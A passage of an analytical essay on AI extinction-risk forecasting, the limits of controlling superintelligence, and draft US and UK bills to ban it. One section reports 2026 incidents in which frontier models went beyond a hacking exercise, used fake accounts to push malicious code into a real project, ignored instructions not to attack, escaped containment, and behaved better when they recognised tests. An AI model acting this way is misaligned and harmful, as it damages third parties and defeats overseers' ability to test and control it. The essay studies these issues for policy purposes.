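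O'Donovan and colleagues also warn, drawing on the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. If that is true of AI, the most confident forecasts of either safety or doom deserve some suspicion.

Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so the nearest substitute is the record of predicting AI progress, which is poor. In a 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3 percent. AI systems reached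 that standard in July 2025.

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI this century at under half a percent, while specialists in the same tournament put it at about 3 percent. Saeri and colleagues concede that their specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. The evidence suggests that specialists understood AI progress somewhat better, although both groups underestimated it. They could still be wrong about extinction, because forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting what it will do to society. Experts have tended to expect AI's social effects too early, even though they expected its new abilities too late. In 2016, for example, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or ten years, but hospitals still employ radiologists a decade later.

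The agreement is therefore good evidence that existential risk from AI is a real possibility that governments shouldn't dismiss, but weak evidence for any particular probability. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, similarly holds that expert opinion can't replace research. Its first edition, in January 2025, described experts' views on losing control of AI as ranging from implausible to likely. Knowing how many experts hold each view would not show which is correct.

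### How much risk is acceptable, and to whom

Even a reliable probability would not determine a policy, because someone has to decide how much risk is too much. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such decisions are also part of the science itself. She uses the old idea of inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim. In one of her examples, rats were exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and pathologists who examined the same slides of the rats' liver tissue at different times counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline slide cancerous makes it more likely that the government will regulate a harmless dose, while calling it healthy makes it more likely that people will get cancer. Douglas therefore thinks scientists have to consider how bad each mistake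 would be.

The same applies to calling AI a "serious" risk. Suppose a researcher thinks failing to warn of a real danger is *k* times as bad as raising a false alarm. If the danger has probability *p*, the expected harm is *pk* from staying silent and 1 − *p* from warning, so it is better to warn whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 10 percent when *k* is 9 and 1 percent when *k* is 99. Two researchers with these two thresholds who both estimate a 5 percent chance of extinction would disagree about whether the risk is serious, even though they agree on every fact.

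A signature on the 2023 statement combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about how much it matters, and only the estimate draws on the signatory's expertise. This limits what the statement can prove. It is also a reason to prefer surveys in which respondents give probabilities over surveys in which they say whether they are "concerned".

Roger Pielke, a political scientist, asks what experts should do when the public may not share their values. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he distinguishes several roles. A science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for one policy. An honest broker sets out the available policies and what each would probably do, and leaves the choice to others. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present a preference for one policy as if the science required it.

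By this standard, the 2025 statement is open advocacy because it explicitly asks for a prohibition. Someone who said that governments must ban superintelligence because experts agree about extinction would be closer to stealth advocacy, since they would be leaving the third, fourth and fifth steps unstated. So would someone who said that governments must wait because experts disagree. No large expert body has yet acted as an honest broker on AI by comparing the estimated risk under mitigation, conditional limits and a prohibition.

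Experts differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. Russell's figure for extinction is perhaps one in 100 million a year. Saeri and colleagues observe that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed national security experts, including retired senior officers and former under secretaries, who have a professional interest in staying ahead of America's rivals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, supported the survey. Still, the result suggests that accepting the argument about rivals doesn't make a person indifferent to the risk.

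The people who decide on a risk are often not the people who bear it. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI's harms but gave them at most moderate responsibility for preventing them, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. Researchers may also be poor judges of what risks the public would accept, because they expect more benefit from AI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In a British government survey of the public, those shares were 57 and 28 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the researchers saw no way for AI to improve people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. The two groups agreed much more about which harms to fear, and both put disinformation, the use of data without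 consent and cybercrime at the top.

### What the public will accept

Polls of the public are evidence of what people would accept, though they can't show how dangerous AI is. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 percent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster used different wording, which probably accounts for some of the spread. Democrats were more worried than Republicans. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of respondents in another poll saw a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

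Fewer people seem to want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow its development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs, so some of the support for slowing down may have little to do with extinction. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies for advanced AI. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, and the option of having no regulation lost every comparison. The institute favours stronger AI rules, and people who choose between two options in a poll have rarely thought about the downsides of either. But the pattern is consistent enough to say that most Americans want more than voluntary promises.

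The polls therefore show more public support for compulsory rules and a slower pace than for a ban, and many experts appear to hold similar views. But all of the polls surveyed Americans. A treaty would also bind people in countries with different hopes for AI, and a company in California could endanger those people without their consent.

### How earlier warnings became limits

In three earlier cases, scientists warned of a large danger from something useful. Agreement among the scientists explains surprisingly little about what happened next.

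Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. America banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, so the negotiators deliberately disregarded it and relied on the broader theory and on models of future damage.

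Several other things made the treaty possible. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when it could see that substitutes were feasible. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. It gave poorer countries more time to comply, and a later amendment gave them money. Governments could tighten the treaty as the evidence improved, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs.

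Climate scientists have reached much firmer agreement than ozone scientists had in 1987. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has reviewed the evidence for governments since 1990, and studies of the published research have found at least 97 percent agreement that people are causing global warming. Yet yearly emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. Fossil fuels powered most of the world's economy, substitutes were expensive for decades, and each country could gain by leaving the cuts to others. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from cuts. Senators who accepted the science voted with those who doubted it because the vote was about cost and foreign competition.

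Molecular biologists came closer to doing what the 2023 pause letter asked for. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might infect people. Researchers complied, as far as anyone knows. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger, but to keep the riskiest experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into binding guidelines for the research it funded in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

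These biologists agreed only that nobody yet knew how serious the danger was, and that waiting a few months to find out would do little harm. Some, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the fears were exaggerated. The biologists could act on their agreement because they knew which experiments to stop, a small number of laboratories did the work, most of those laboratories relied on public grants, and hardly anyone stood to lose money.

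AI has some of these features. A few companies build the most advanced systems, as with CFCs, and many of the people asking for restraint do the work themselves, as with recombinant DNA. In most other respects AI looks more like fossil fuels. The companies have no substitute to sell, they have raised enormous sums on the expectation of rapid progress, and governments see AI as a source of national power. The biologists' pause also depended on being able to learn something useful during it. They tested whether altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and the results were reassuring. AI researchers would need comparable experiments on whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves, and they would have to decide beforehand which results would count as reassuring.

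## What a finding about controllability would imply

Researchers have to define control before they can decide which results would be reassuring. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
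- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to a gym because it predicts that a workout would do him good.

The car's judgement plays a larger part at each step, and by the last one Yampolskiy considers the AI to be in control. His categories describe who decides what the system does. Loss of control, as defined earlier, concerns the narrower question of whether people can still correct, restrain or shut down the system. By that definition, a car that drove to the gym uninvited would still be under human control if the passenger could always cancel the trip.

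*Position* (2026), a paper on why AI safety requires controllability, similarly separates alignment from controllability. Alignment is whether a system tends to act on the values its makers intended, and controllability is whether people keep a reliable last line of defence when it doesn't. A system that behaved well but nobody could stop would be aligned but uncontrollable, and the paper suggests that deploying it might be unacceptable, however useful it was expected to be.

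A third idea, corrigibility, connects them. A corrigible system cooperates when people try to shut it down or change its goals, even if it has an incentive to resist. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can make a system corrigible if it is capable enough to resist.

### Yampolskiy's argument that full control is impossible

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that none of the four kinds of control can guarantee both safety and control.

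He argues against explicit control with the paradox of ordering an AI to "Disobey!" Obeying the order means disobeying it, and disobeying it is also a failure to follow an order. His argument against delegated control concerns a proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and were more mature. The wishes of these improved people might be as foreign to us as those of a distant descendant. The AI would then have to overrule the people now alive or turn them into people who agreed with it. Implicit and aligned control are mixtures of the two extremes, so he thinks they trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither. He concludes that an AI cannot both protect and respect humanity.

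He also cites results from other fields. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, for instance, showed that a regulator that works by reacting to errors can never be perfect, because if it held the error at exactly zero, it would receive no information about what to correct.

The paradox proves only that no system can carry out an order that contradicts itself. The same is true of a soldier, and it doesn't affect whether anyone can turn the system off. An AI that said it could not follow such an order and waited for another would still be under control. Ashby's result is similarly limited, because a thermostat, which reacts to errors and is never perfect, still keeps a house warm.

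The argument about delegation is better because it doesn't depend on a paradox. If a system knows better than people do, people can keep a veto and lose some of the benefit of its knowledge, or give up the veto and lose control. But that is a choice about how much to delegate, and Yampolskiy accepts that an intermediate system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". His case against building one therefore also rests on the claim that partial safety is never enough when humanity could be lost. Whether that is right depends on how large the remaining risk is and how long it lasts.

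### The argument from the halting problem

A second line of argument starts from a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. No program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which became a journal article in 2021, use it to show that no program can reliably detect harmful programs either. The proof goes as follows:

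1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. It takes any program and its input, and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. Asking the checker about the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

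Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. Strict containment would mean blocking it whenever it was about to do harm and letting it act otherwise. That requires the perfect checker, so they conclude that containment is impossible. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every yes-or-no question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all programs. By this reasoning, nobody could even build a general test for whether a machine is superintelligent.

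The proof is correct, but it applies to a phone app as much as to a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves point out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that they are safe. Superintelligence differs in how much harm one failure could do, which computability theory can't measure.

### Whether anyone could design a safe system

The main objection is that a result about all possible programs does not rule out designing a safe one. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever print the letter X, but a beginner can write a program that never prints it.

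Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this into a proposal in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI after it has been built. Engineers could instead start from a few components that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof, which would still allow infinitely many systems. In one of their designs, a "judge" program examines each output of an ordinary model that always finishes its computation, and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless default. The whole system therefore never produces an output that the judge rejects, whatever happens inside the model.

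Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers already verify software for uses such as train scheduling, but only for very restricted programs and inputs. They think such restrictions would be unworkable for a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change, because it would need the state of the world as input. This is their judgement about how useful a restricted machine would be, and their theorem doesn't prove it.

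Melo and colleagues run into the same difficulty, because somebody has to write the judge. A program can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises whether a long engineering plan would end in disaster. Melo and colleagues concede that this is the main practical problem. Checking every input in advance would not work either, because an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values.

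The most useful recent result on what a checker can and can't do comes from Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. He imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program and decides whether to run it. The program must never perform one forbidden action, which he calls opening the safe. If a program opens the safe, anyone watching will eventually see it. But no finite set of rules backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe program. One of his examples searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

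Even a longer rulebook can't cover every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of *n* bits leaves out some safe program about *n* bits long. A limit on running time makes every program checkable in principle, but checking some programs takes almost the whole limit, which is hardly faster than running them.

However, a gatekeeper doesn't have to work out whether every program is dangerous. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It could, for example, reject any program containing an instruction to open the safe. That would exclude some harmless programs that never reach the instruction, but it would admit no dangerous ones. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases are atypical and come from adversarial design. This is less reassuring for superintelligence than for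 ordinary software, because people fear that a superintelligent system would search for gaps in the checks.

*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI system's powers. In its mathematical model, people can keep their authority without proving that the system is always correct. The conditions include giving the system no say over irreversible decisions and no direct control of critical resources. The theorem assumes that these boundaries hold, but the dispute is about whether a superintelligence could get around them. Current practice may also be moving away from these conditions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that organisations already give AI agents broad network access to defend critical infrastructure.

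Other new impossibility arguments also don't rule out all control. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to alignment but accepts that a program can check structural features of another program, such as its size. Lawmakers or engineers could therefore require a structure that rules out certain harms. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's work and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. That alone would not make it uncontrollable, since weak chess players can turn off a strong chess program even though they can't predict its moves.

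### Five possible findings

If mathematicians proved that no design would let people keep control of a superintelligence, even if they tolerated a small chance of failure, scientists could never honestly reach the agreement that the 2025 statement requires for lifting its prohibition. The prohibition would then become permanent, although it was designed to end.

Such a proof would also weaken the argument about rivals, since nobody would gain by winning the race. Yampolskiy quotes Paul Christiano as saying that proving the problem impossible would help people coordinate because "no one wants to build an unaligned AI system". The proof would justify limits on superintelligence and on the steps that lead directly to it, but not limits on systems such as medical image classifiers. Even if Yampolskiy's own argument succeeded, it would not be such a proof, because it only rules out complete certainty.

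Researchers might find that one design can't be controlled, for instance by showing that nobody can detect hidden goals in large neural networks trained by current methods. Governments would then have reason to ban that design above some level of capability and to fund others, such as systems built from verified parts. Although the ban would cover only one design, it could stop frontier development until somebody made a different approach work, which could take years, because the leading companies all use broadly similar methods.

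**Nobody knows how to control advanced AI or has proved whether it is possible.** In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible". One means there is a mathematical proof, and the other means "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky says he has only ever meant the second, which someone could truthfully say the day before a breakthrough. Christiano thinks early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it can't be solved.

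Researchers also disagree about what training tends to produce. Christiano has argued that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable, so that small errors would correct themselves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems will more often have settled goals, to which a human override is mainly an obstacle. It acknowledges that no result yet decides between these views.

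This finding supports more research and counts against a permanent ban. Whether development should stop in the meantime depends instead on who bears the burden of proof. Neither MIRI nor Anthropic has a plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but MIRI would halt development and Anthropic continues it.

A finding that control works only up to a certain level of capability would support a ceiling at which development must stop until methods of control improve. The ceiling would have to be some way below the level at which control fails.

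*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes one way to find that point. Developers give an AI the goal of shutting itself down, but put the shutdown button outside an inner enclosure. An AI capable enough to break out will do so and press the button. If developers increase capability in small steps and test each system before building the next, this should happen before they build one that endangers people. The paper's informal theorem is that they would then never create a dangerous AI, but one of its assumptions is that they stop building stronger systems as soon as an AI presses the button. Something other than the test would have to make competing companies stop.

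A ceiling for single models may also be too high for groups of them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) points out that limited tests of individual agents don't establish that people can correct a whole system. If agents create other agents, a shutdown order has to reach the new agents too.

**If control worked fully**, the argument that superintelligence should be banned because nobody could control it would fail. But a system that always obeyed would obey whoever held it, including a terrorist or a dictator. If only a few people had access, they could acquire the kind of power that Scher and colleagues fear. *Position* lists the question of who may interrupt or override an AI system among the governance problems that stronger controllability would create. Governments might still want strict security for model weights and licences for users, and citizens would want checks on governments.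 Developers who found the control method too expensive would use it only if the law required it.

### When control is good but imperfect

In practice, control would probably be partial. If there is the same chance *r* of an irreversible failure each year, the probability of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of irreversible failure | Chance of getting through 10 years | Chance of getting through 100 years |
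|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

A government that allowed a system with a 1 percent yearly risk of disaster would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no disaster in the first decade. It might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the critics had exaggerated. Over a century, disaster would be more likely than not.

The number of systems also matters. If ten companies each ran a system with a 0.1 percent yearly risk, and the failures were independent, the combined risk would be almost 1 percent a year, and the chance of surviving a century would fall from 90 percent to 37 percent. A licensing authority that judged each system separately could approve all ten without noticing the combined risk.

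These figures give Yampolskiy some support, since any constant risk, however small, makes failure almost certain if it continues for long enough. But the risk could decline. If it began at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the chance of getting through the century would be about 82 percent, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would be almost the same. Partial safety can therefore be enough in the long run if control improves faster than the systems become dangerous. Most people would still find an 18 percent chance of catastrophe far too high, so there is reason to reduce the risk before starting rather than afterwards.

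### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the worst case the model tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project, using fake accounts to press for approval. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions during AISI's tests.

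Järviniemi and colleagues then recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models they compared frequently attacked in situations where the models said an attack would cause real harm. So an operator can't reliably predict what a model will do by asking it what is permitted.

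Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a failure rate, because the first scan found only 9.2 million transcripts that warranted a closer look for internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website, had minimal impact. At OpenAI, the attack on Hugging Face and a later escape to the internet led to the two pauses.

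None of these was a permanent loss of control, since people found the problem and could still stop and change the systems. But containment failed, and the models did not stay within the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these failures to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

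Estimating a yearly risk from such incidents requires several more numbers. Suppose companies run a million long tasks a year, 1 in 1,000 goes seriously out of bounds, monitors miss 1 in 1,000 of those, and 1 in 100 of the missed cases causes irreversible catastrophe. The risk is then about 1 percent a year. If the monitors missed 1 in 100 instead, it would be nearly 10 percent. Developers can roughly estimate the first three numbers. The last is probably close to zero for today's models, and nobody knows how fast it would rise as models became more capable.

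### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Newer models have done better in some tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked when Järviniemi and colleagues put it in the recreated situation. They think this may be partly because the model more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test, and models that reason this way generally don't attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

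The distinction matters a great deal for policy. If training has improved, people have more control than they did in July. But if the models have only become better at recognising tests, the lower rates are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. If a model passes 100 tests but recognises 43 of them, only the other 57 are good evidence of how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test. Passing those 57 can show only that its failure rate is below about 5 percent, compared with about 3 percent if all 100 counted.

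The figure of 43 is realistic. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

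Monitoring deployed models would help, because it doesn't depend on a test. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

There is no sign yet of a capability level at which control suddenly fails. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes broke the rules of its hacking exercises, but more capable models did not consistently do so more or less often than weaker ones. AISI concludes that training methods matter a lot. The results are mildly encouraging because they suggest that greater capability doesn't automatically make a model less obedient. But they don't show lawmakers where to set a capability limit if they want one, and a capable model that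 breaks the rules as often as a weak one can do more damage each time.

The evidence best fits the finding that nobody has either a reliable method for controlling advanced AI or a proof that control is impossible. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved", and developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended. The incidents show that today's methods are unreliable, but they don't rule out better ones.

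### What would make a finding convincing

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can watch a program and confirm that it is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Similarly, a single clear failure can refute a claim that people control an AI system, while a long run of successes only makes the claim more plausible.

A convincing proof that control is impossible would have to describe systems that developers might really build. It would have to treat a system as controlled if the risk stayed below some small figure, since few people demand a risk of exactly zero. It would also have to show that restricting the design, as Melo and colleagues propose, wouldn't make control possible. Software can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but engineers would have to judge whether the assumptions fit real machines. None of the arguments above meets all these conditions.

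To show convincingly that they can control AI systems, developers would need both a good record and a theory of why their method works. A record alone would take too long to build, since showing with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk was below 0.1 percent would require about 3,000 system-years without an irreversible failure. Developers could learn more by predicting how often the next, more capable model would break its limits and stating beforehand which results would make them abandon the theory. Outside teams could also train models to misbehave secretly and see whether the developers' methods detected it. If the predictions held for several generations of models, regulators would have good grounds for raising a ceiling by one step. Extending the conclusion to superintelligence would still depend on the theory alone.

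Developers have the best access to the evidence and the most to gain from a favourable result. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* bases its argument on a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. IAPS warns that a misaligned model could sabotage the tools used to test it, so a model's opinion of its own safety should carry little weight.

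Government institutes are more independent. AISI tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But it needs the companies' cooperation, and its own security failed in July. After that incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers from both organisations study the unredacted transcripts. Each organisation published its own analysis, and they shared the evidence with METR for a third review. This is a good model for a larger finding, although researchers with access to the same transcripts didn't settle why Opus 5.5 behaved better. That would take an experiment in which the two explanations, better training and recognition of the test, predicted different results.

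A finding meant to lift an international ban would have to persuade rival governments too. Scientists in China and the United States would have little reason to trust a company in the other country that said its superintelligence was controllable. To check, they would need access to models that companies treat as trade secrets and governments may treat as military ones. It would help if some of the people who designed the tests expected control to fail, and if everyone agreed, before seeing the results, on what would count as failure.

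## How limits would be written and enforced

A law against superintelligence has to describe something nobody has built. The description must be precise enough that developers know in advance what is illegal and officials can tell when someone has broken the law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Sanders and Casar, defines the forbidden system by comparing it with people. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Sobel introduced in the British Parliament, defines it by what it could do to the state. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mostly avoids the need for a definition by limiting how much computation goes into training.

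### Whether the definitions cover existing AI

The summary that Sanders and Casar published in early September 2026, almost three weeks before the bill itself, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Whether this includes existing AI depends on which humans are the standard. Suppose a court chose 100 written tasks, and a current model beat the median adult on 85 of them but the best specialist on only 10. The model would easily meet the definition if the standard were the median adult, but not if it were the best specialist. The summary doesn't specify which to use, or how many domains make a broad range. Read literally, it probably covers the best chatbots of 2026, since few adults could match them across law, programming and a dozen languages.

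The sponsors may have seen the problem. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text they introduced on 23 September applies to a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call and Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) also describe a system that exceeds people, so the sponsors have probably dropped the word "match". That helps, but a court would still have to decide whether the system must exceed ordinary people or experts.

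Existing AI is more likely to fall under another part of the bill. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a strong objection if having one of the traits is enough to make a system illegal. In Stan's milder account, a system's ability to modify itself is a warning sign for officials to watch for. The early summary also has a new federal department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep selling a model after removing the trait. But nobody knows how to reliably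 remove deception from a model, so for that trait the milder reading could also amount to a ban.

The British definition is based on the threat a system poses to the state rather than on a comparison with people. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A program that outperformed every living mathematician would be legal if it could do none of this. The definition is closer to what worried experts fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it, because the only direct test is to let the system try. It may also be too broad, since "circumvent" could cover a hacking system that helped a gang evade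 the police, if a court thought the damage to national security serious enough.

Other proposed definitions combine several conditions. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate British proposal that defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The "and" suggests that a system would have to be capable of all three. A 2025 US Senate bill combines long-term autonomous operation with superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation. Adding conditions protects more existing products but gives developers more ways to argue that a dangerous system falls outside the law.

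### The American pause and its penalties

It is hard to say when a system has become superintelligent, so the Sanders–Casar bill would also stop work earlier. Stan reports that it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

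Neither condition depends on evidence that AI has become safer. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts unfilled, or end it quickly by hiring fast and publishing weak rules. After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that the company would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

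The ban would apply to every person and organisation under American jurisdiction. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, but the sponsors' early summary mentions no register of chips or data centres. The department could therefore monitor companies that filed plans much more easily than it could find any that didn't.

The maximum sentence of 20 years also applies to attempts to get around the rules. The sponsors note that it is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The definition of superintelligence matters because an engineer training a large model, unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, may not know until training ends whether the model will exceed people in most domains. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The compute threshold would survive such a challenge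 more easily than the definition.

### The British bill and its precursors

ControlAI wrote its draft with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short case for a new law. The definition quoted in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, matches ControlAI's draft except that it has "capability" instead of "capabilities". The statement of purpose that Stan quotes is nearly identical to the draft's. MPs often introduce bills of this kind before publishing a full text, so the final wording could still change. The details below come from the draft.

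The draft puts most of its practical restrictions on precursors, things that it treats as steps towards superintelligence. There are three kinds:

- **Resources** are measurable inputs to development, and computation is the one that ministers would have to include. The draft doesn't cap it. Designated suppliers would instead record who uses their computing power, how much and for what, and any supplier would have to report suspected crimes.
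- **Skills** are capabilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The initial list is hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction.
- **Accelerants** are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The only one on the initial list is automated AI research.

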